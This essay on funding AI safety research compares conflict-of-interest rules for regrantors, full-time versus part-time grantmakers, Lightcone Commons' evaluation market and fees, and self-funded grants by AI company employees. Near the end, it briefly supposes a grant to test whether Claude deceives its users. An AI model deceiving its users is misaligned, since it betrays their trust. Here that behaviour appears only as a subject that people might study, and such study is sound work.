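With half funding, Maya pays $20,000 and leaves the rest to an independent donor, who is as good a judge as the signatory. The protection depends on what Tom can do with half the money. If he can't start with less than $40,000, the other donor has a veto and the result is the same as with a second signature. If $20,000 pays for half the work, Maya has funded that half without anyone else's approval.

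The table shows how much good each rule adds, on average, compared with spending the same money elsewhere, assuming that Tom's project can be split and that nobody else funds him if Maya withdraws.

| Rule | What informs the decision | Protection | Strong project | Weak project |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure only | All Maya's knowledge | Readers can discount her view afterwards | +20 | −5 |
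| Full recusal | Nothing from Maya, unless she writes a reference | She has no say | 0 | 0 |
| Second signatory | Maya's knowledge and an independent check | Someone else can refuse | +16 | −1.5 |
| Half funding | Maya's knowledge for half, another donor's judgment for the rest | Only half the money goes unchecked | +18 | −3.25 |

The best rule depends on how often mentors propose strong projects. If half of their proposals are strong, disclosure adds 7.5 units per proposal and a second signature adds 7.25, so the extra signature does slightly more harm than good. If only one in five is strong, disclosure adds nothing on average and a second signature adds 2. Half funding falls midway between the two in both cases. Full recusal beats disclosure only when fewer than one in five is strong. Nanda argues that he is pickier about mentees than about grants, which amounts to saying that his proposals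 are mostly strong. If he is right, disclosure is enough for him, but a platform can't know whether the same is true of a new regrantor.

If independent donors copy Maya, half funding gives no more protection than disclosure. This is a risk on Manifund, where Hubinger's endorsement helped bring Kidd to Timaeus. Kidd gave $20,000, half the cost of a paper, because his budget was small, and he invited other regrantors to fund the rest. Hubinger had already paid by then.

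Checking also takes time. In Maya's case a unit is worth $1,000, so when one proposal in five is strong, a second signature is worth $2,000. If the signatory is another researcher whose time is worth $500 an hour, the check saves money only if it takes him less than four hours. On a $4,000 grant with the same proportions, the limit would be 24 minutes, and a platform would do better to ask only for disclosure.

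## Which parts of grantmaking need a working researcher

A second signatory shares the researcher's decision, and other people could do much of the rest of her grantmaking work. Making a grant involves five tasks: finding the applicant, assessing the technical work, deciding whether to fund it, paying the money after some checks, and following up. Only some of these tasks use what a researcher learns in her main job.

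| Task | Who can do it well |
|---|---|
| Finding the applicant | Anyone with good contacts in the field, though half-finished technical ideas often reach a working researcher first |
| Technical assessment | Someone with research experience in the subject, or a working researcher where methods change quickly |
| Decision | Someone with enough research experience to weigh expert advice, and time to compare many projects |
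| Payment and checks | An administrator |
| Follow-up | An administrator for deadlines and spending, someone with research experience for the results |

Grantmakers may devise a proposal themselves and then look for someone to carry it out, according to 80,000 Hours' careers guide *Grantmaking for AI safety*. Writing a good technical proposal takes research experience, but recruiting someone to lead the project can take weeks, which a regrantor with five hours a month doesn't have.

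Technical assessment is the part of grantmaking that most deserves a researcher's time, and funders who lack it lose good projects. The blog Astral Codex Ten runs a grants programme that covers many subjects. Its *ACX Grants Results 2025* (2025) reports 654 applications and 42 grants, and explains that the team turned down some good ideas because it couldn't evaluate them deeply enough. The team turned down others because of complicated conflicts of interest, so recruiting more insiders might have solved the evaluation problem but made the conflicts worse.

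Much of an assessment is about the applicant, though. *What's wrong with grantmaking* discusses questions about "applicant fit", such as whether the person can execute the proposal and how strongly former colleagues endorse them. A program officer who isn't a working researcher can call those colleagues.

Sending money doesn't require a researcher, though it is harder than it sounds. Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, concluded after his first round that "Sending money is terrible", and Manifund handled the payouts for later rounds. Checking is mostly clerical too, though noticing faked data takes an expert. Misconduct is harder to catch with a checklist. Young (2026), in *What concrete mistakes did we/people make around FTX regranting?*, worried that the field might be back in a period of "freewheeling regranting much like 2022". He wanted somewhere for people to report problems,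 but didn't know how to keep it from having a chilling effect.

Following up on results takes the same knowledge as assessing a proposal, but it is easier because the work exists. Some funders pay only once the work is done. Max Harms runs a small fund for research on corrigibility, the property of an AI system that lets people correct it or shut it down. *Corrigibility Prizes for Existing Work* (Harms, 2026) describes how he awarded $27,000 in July and another $48,000 in September to about two dozen researchers for work they had already done. He didn't have to guess whether they would finish, but he still had to judge which results mattered, and he admitted that the awards represented "only my single perspective". Prizes also can't cover the living expenses of someone who hasn't started.

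### More time or more expertise?

The case for full-time staff is strongest when deciding whether to fund a project, because comparing it with everything else the money could buy takes time. Manifund replies that many people's first $100,000 of grants will be better than a professional's last $100,000.

Suppose that any grantmaker's spending becomes less effective as it grows, with the *k*-th $100,000 doing 1/√*k* as much good as the first. The fourth $100,000 then does half as much good as the first, and the hundredth does a tenth as much. A professional who has already given away $10 million would do only about a tenth as much good with the next $100,000 as with the first. A regrantor whose best idea is a fifth as good as the professional's best would do about twice as much good with that money.

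But the donor could hire a new program officer, who would start with her best ideas. Her later grants would do less good than her first, and at an invented rate of decline, if she gave away $2 million, her average $100,000 would do 38 per cent as much good as her first $100,000. Ignoring her salary, twenty regrantors with $100,000 each would do more good than she would if their best ideas were, on average, more than 38 per cent as good as her best one. That seems achievable if the regrantors know different parts of the field, but less so if they all back the same few organisations, and several of Manifund's regrantors did back the same one, Forethought. A slower rate of decline would favour the program officer.

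The regrantors would also have less time for each decision. Manifund's more ambitious plan for 2026 has 35 regrantors sharing $4 million. At five hours a month each, they would work a total of 2,100 hours a year, about as much as one full-time program officer, though the donor would gain access to 35 people's contacts.

Manifund also argues that part-timers are easier to add than staff, because a foundation's growth can be limited by hiring, management, training or trust. Favaloro, who worked on technical AI safety grants at Manifund's largest competitor, Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), wrote that a shortage of grantmaking capacity had held back the foundation's giving, partly because technical grantmakers were hard to hire. But adding regrantors only works up to a point. Giving away the roughly $1 billion that Coefficient Giving expected to spend on AI safety in 2026 would take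 10,000 budgets of $100,000. A platform would have to give its regrantors much bigger budgets long before it reached that scale, and the advantage of everyone's first $100,000 would shrink.

Favaloro added that his team looked for grants it was missing and found surprisingly few excellent projects that were ready to start. If that is still true, the field may need people who create projects more than it needs people who choose among them. A researcher can suggest an idea to a student over lunch, but founding an organisation around it is closer to a full-time job.

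Full-time grantmakers can also be quick, so the need for speed isn't enough reason to use working researchers. Longview tells donors that the full-time grantmakers behind its pooled fund can act on urgent opportunities within days. Longview makes this claim while asking for donations, and Manifund is also asking for donations when it praises regranting.

Rebecca Kagan, a former Long-Term Future Fund manager, wanted the fund to have a full-time chair and managers with more time and less expertise. In 2023 Bergal, the chair, announced that she would step down by the end of October, and invited people to express interest in succeeding her or becoming managers. By July 2026 the fund's head was Caleb Parikh, who divided his time between it and another grantmaker, the AI Risk Mitigation Fund, where he was managing director. Only the Long-Term Future Fund's replacement, the Transformative AI Fund,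 has the full-time head that Kagan wanted.

Full-time staff don't have to come from research. Someone who has made grants in public health might know more than an alignment researcher about budgets, references and failing charities. Researchers who become grantmakers may see the merits of a research proposal more easily than those of a lobbying campaign, and they may be friendly with the people who write research proposals. Written scoring rubrics could help correct this bias toward research if they gave enough weight to other kinds of work.

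There are good replies to this for technical grants. Pier and colleagues found that the outcome of an NIH application seems to depend heavily on the reviewer, despite formal scoring. Zvi Mowshowitz thinks new donors are already too likely to end up with bureaucratic, conservative regranting organisations that all make the same mistakes. Experience from other fields also doesn't help anyone tell a sound interpretability experiment from a flawed one. These replies are weaker for a $300,000 campaign to change a law, where an alignment researcher is as much an amateur as anyone else.

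A foundation can also divide the work among its own staff. Open Philanthropy's *New roles on my team* advertised one job for a specialist in a single subfield, such as interpretability or alignment theory, and another for an executive assistant, which required far less technical skill.

### How Lightcone Commons divides the work

Oliver Habryka's platform Lightcone Commons, launched in July 2026, separates judging projects from controlling the money. As he explains in *Lightcone Commons*, each evaluator writes a funding order describing how she would spend money if she were the only funder. She might fund project Alpha until another dollar there did no more good than a dollar for Beta, then fund both until a dollar for Gamma would do as much good. She can leave out projects she doesn't understand and include ones that never applied.

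Funders write the same kind of list, but they can include evaluators as well as projects. A funder might follow Alice's recommendations up to a certain amount and then divide the rest between Alice's and Bob's recommendations. The software calculates where everyone's money would go, and funders can change their lists or withdraw before they lock in the result.

When two funders want the same project, they split the cost in proportion to their total giving. Suppose one is giving away $3 million and would pay up to $100,000 for a project, while another is giving away $1 million and would pay up to $150,000. They share the first $100,000 three to one, so the larger funder pays $75,000 and the smaller pays $25,000. The smaller funder then pays the last $50,000 alone. This is meant to prevent the kind of waiting that delayed the first money for Timaeus. Lightcone Commons' *An end-to-end platform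 for ambitious philanthropy* says everyone in nonprofit funding "wants to be last", because they can then save their money for things that only they care about. A funder could still leave a project off her list in the hope that others will pay. Mowshowitz says people can game the system a little, but not without making it obvious.

Nobody can veto a grant on Lightcone Commons. An expert who objects to a project can only argue against it and decline to recommend it, whereas at the Long-Term Future Fund one expert's private objection could come close to ending a policy project. Habryka can still refuse to process a payment through his own nonprofit or company, but the funder can then send the money herself. A project therefore needs one enthusiastic evaluator backed by funders, much as a Manifund applicant needs one regrantor, but the funders can read the other evaluators' criticism before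 they pay.

Relying on evaluators saves a funder most of the work. Habryka estimates that a funder needs two or three hours if she brings her own evaluator, about ten if she has to choose which unfamiliar evaluators to trust, and about 50 if she ranks projects directly.

### Who the evaluators are and what their fee rewards

Few of the first evaluators were working researchers. Habryka named seven for the first round: himself, Mowshowitz, Parikh, the blogger Elizabeth Van Nostrand, Yafah Edelman of Epoch AI, and Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Yudkowsky did some of the earliest alignment research, but none of the seven clearly spends most of their time doing or supervising it now. Habryka's list of people he hoped to recruit had better examples of working researchers, including Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind,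 and Richard Ngo, who has since joined.

This fits Habryka's earlier practice. Lightcone Infrastructure's *Launching Lightspeed Grants* described the programme's five or so evaluators as people with strong general reasoning and networks that included applicants and their referees. Habryka seems to think that evaluators need good judgment and the ability to consult experts, but only sometimes need to be experts themselves.

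By mid-November 2026 the platform had decided its first round of grants. Habryka had expected the round to distribute $15 million to $25 million. Jaan Tallinn had offered $10 million if other funders matched it, and Dustin Moskovitz about $5 million. A few weeks is too soon to tell whether the evaluators chose well. Outsiders may find it hard to judge even later, because the terms in Lightcone Commons' *Apply for funding* let funders and evaluators each decide whether to publish their grants or rankings. An evaluator whose favourites failed could keep her ranking private, which a Manifund regrantor usually can't do.

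Evaluators keep their 2 per cent fee whether or not the projects succeed, so the fee rewards them for winning funders' trust. They can do that by judging well, but also by writing persuasively or sharing the funders' tastes. Habryka tells evaluators that rankings that cover more applications are more useful to funders, and that people who avoid discussion will probably direct less money.

That is a poor deal for a specialist. Suppose a researcher ranks a dozen interpretability proposals that need $600,000 in total, and funders follow her advice on half of that. She earns $6,000. If she spends the suggested minimum of 40 to 50 hours getting started, she makes $120 to $150 an hour, and a generalist who ranked everything could earn several times as much.

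The fee also means that evaluators earn far more per hour on big grants. A $1 million grant to a well-known organisation earns the evaluator $20,000, and a $10,000 grant to a student earns her $200. If each takes four hours to assess, she earns $5,000 an hour for the first and $50 an hour for the second, even though other funders are more likely to miss the student's project. Evaluators may well care more about doing good than about the fee, and a funder can drop anyone who recommends only safe choices. But funders won't learn much from results for several years, long after the evaluator has received her fee.

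### Testing a $10,000 grant by repayment

Rounds take months, so funders on the platform can also give a "direct grantor" a budget for immediate grants. The funder can review each grant herself, rely on the staff's checklist, or let the money go out as soon as possible.

Suppose a researcher gives $10,000 to a student whose experiment can't wait. In the next round, evaluators and funders consider the same project. The first $10,000 they allocate to it goes back into the researcher's budget, and the student receives any remainder.

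| Next round allocates | Returned to the researcher's budget | New money for the student | Student's total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $0 | $0 | $10,000 |
| $6,000 | $6,000 | $0 | $10,000 |
| $10,000 | $10,000 | $0 | $10,000 |
| $50,000 | $10,000 | $40,000 | $50,000 |

The student keeps the first grant in every case, and the researcher bears the risk. If later rounds repay a share *p* of what she spends, a budget of *B* will eventually pay for *B* / (1 − *p*) in grants. With $100,000, she can give away only $100,000 if nobody else supports her choices, $200,000 if later rounds repay half of her grants, and $1 million if they repay nine-tenths.

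This is a quicker test than waiting to see how the research turns out, and it catches some of a lone regrantor's mistakes. For example, a mentor who funds a weak student will probably lose the money from her budget. But the test measures whether other people agree with the grantor. If she picks popular projects, she gets repaid, even though they would have received money within a few months anyway and she has mostly saved them time. A colleague who funds a good but strange project bears the full cost, yet funding strange projects that others would reject is the best reason to give a researcher her own budget. Habryka encourages funders to repay part of the cost when a project narrowly misses, and to enlarge the budgets of people whose grants later look very valuable. That would help if the evaluators eventually recognise a strange project's value.

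The Survival and Flourishing Fund's speculators have already been through a similar test. The fund reports that in 2025 they had paid out $0.59 million more than its recommenders went on to recommend for the same organisations. That is small compared with the $34.33 million recommended in the whole round, so the two groups broadly agreed. But an application normally needed a speculator's support before recommenders would consider it on equal terms, and they may have taken that support as a good sign. Habryka has dropped the requirement, which should make repayment on his platform a somewhat more independent test, though evaluators may still defer to a respected researcher if they know she has already paid.

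### Advisers, guests and small budgets

A donor who wants only a researcher's technical judgment can pay for it by the hour. Open Philanthropy's *A Call for AI Safety Research* offered roughly $40 million over five months for work in research areas that staff had listed in consultation with technical advisers. Such advice takes little of a researcher's time and can affect far more money than a regrantor controls. An adviser may still favor her own agenda, since getting her subject onto the list may benefit everyone who works on it, including her. Her influence is also harder to see than a regrantor's, because no single grant is attributed to her. A foundation can limit both problems by consulting advisers who disagree with each other and publishing their names.

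Temporary appointments give the researcher a vote but limit the time she loses. *July 2021*, by Bergal, Habryka and colleagues, reported that the Long-Term Future Fund had taken on Luisa Rodriguez as a guest manager for June and July. At six hours a week, two months comes to about 50 hours, almost as much as Manifund asks of a regrantor in a year. A guest's colleagues can question her reasoning, and a fund can keep guests who do well. Evan Hubinger was a guest before he became a permanent manager. However, new managers took up a lot of Bergal's time, and a guest who leaves after eight weeks has barely made up for it and won't be there to follow up on her grants.

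Small budgets limit the damage that any one person can do. The round described in Manifund's *grantmaking.ai* gives out $1 million in grants of $5,000 to $50,000, enough for 20 to 200 projects. Manifund handles the payments, and the reviewers include Ryan Kidd, Gavin Leech and Marcus Abramovitch. Leech listed what he was looking for, including critiques and "weird maybe-cool ideas", so applicants could see where he might be partial. The $50,000 cap does little to stop a reviewer from favouring a mentee, whose project may need only $15,000 of computing. Small grants also take a lot of time relative to their size.

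### When the money is the researcher's own

In 2026 Manifund wrote that many of its best regrantors had been employees of AI companies, who had good taste in projects but, until then, no cash to spend. It invited them to fund some or all of their own budgets, which it had piloted with Leo Gao's microgrants. Anthropic has since gone public, as *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking* (Chen, 2026) noted. This should make it easier for its employees to turn shares into donations.

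Manifund's service is useful because wealthy employees often give through donor-advised funds, charitable accounts that usually pay only established charities. Without it, a student who needs $10,000 for computing would have to find a charity to receive the money for him. Manifund receives the money, gets the agreement signed and sends the payment, so the researcher making the grant can concentrate on finding and assessing projects. She still loses research time, as Bergal warned, but she doesn't have to persuade a donor that her judgment is worth that time.

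A researcher who grants only her own money has no conflict with a donor. In Danielle Li's model, the funder bears the loss when a biased adviser recommends a weaker project. If the adviser is also the funder, she is free to accept that loss. But if Manifund's other donors provide half of her budget, they bear half of the loss from her favouritism.

Giving her own money doesn't improve a researcher's relationships with applicants. A student may still hide bad news from her because she could give him $10,000, or add her name to his paper out of gratitude. He may feel more indebted than he would if the money came from a foundation. Her public praise can also mislead other funders, who need to know about her ties to the applicant whoever paid for the grant. Manifund promotes public explanations to self-funded regrantors because other funders read them.

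Employees of AI companies have another conflict of interest, which becomes more direct once they can sell their shares. Suppose an Anthropic researcher receives a request for $20,000 to test whether Claude deceives its users. A damaging result might lower the price of her remaining shares and annoy her employer. She may fund it anyway, since people who give money to AI safety presumably want to know the result. But if she turns it down, nobody can tell whether the shares influenced her. An ordinary conflict statement about mentees and co-authors wouldn't cover this, so she should also say where she works and whether she still owns stock.

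Some self-funded regrantors will invest as well as donate. Jueyan Zhang, who runs the fund AISTOF, arranged a $400,000 investment in the company Equistamp and a $400,000 loan to Ink & Switch through Manifund. Manifund's general policy is to return the proceeds of a successful investment to the regrantor's Manifund account. She then has more to give away, though she isn't personally richer. She may also find it harder to be fair to a nonprofit that competes with a company she has backed.
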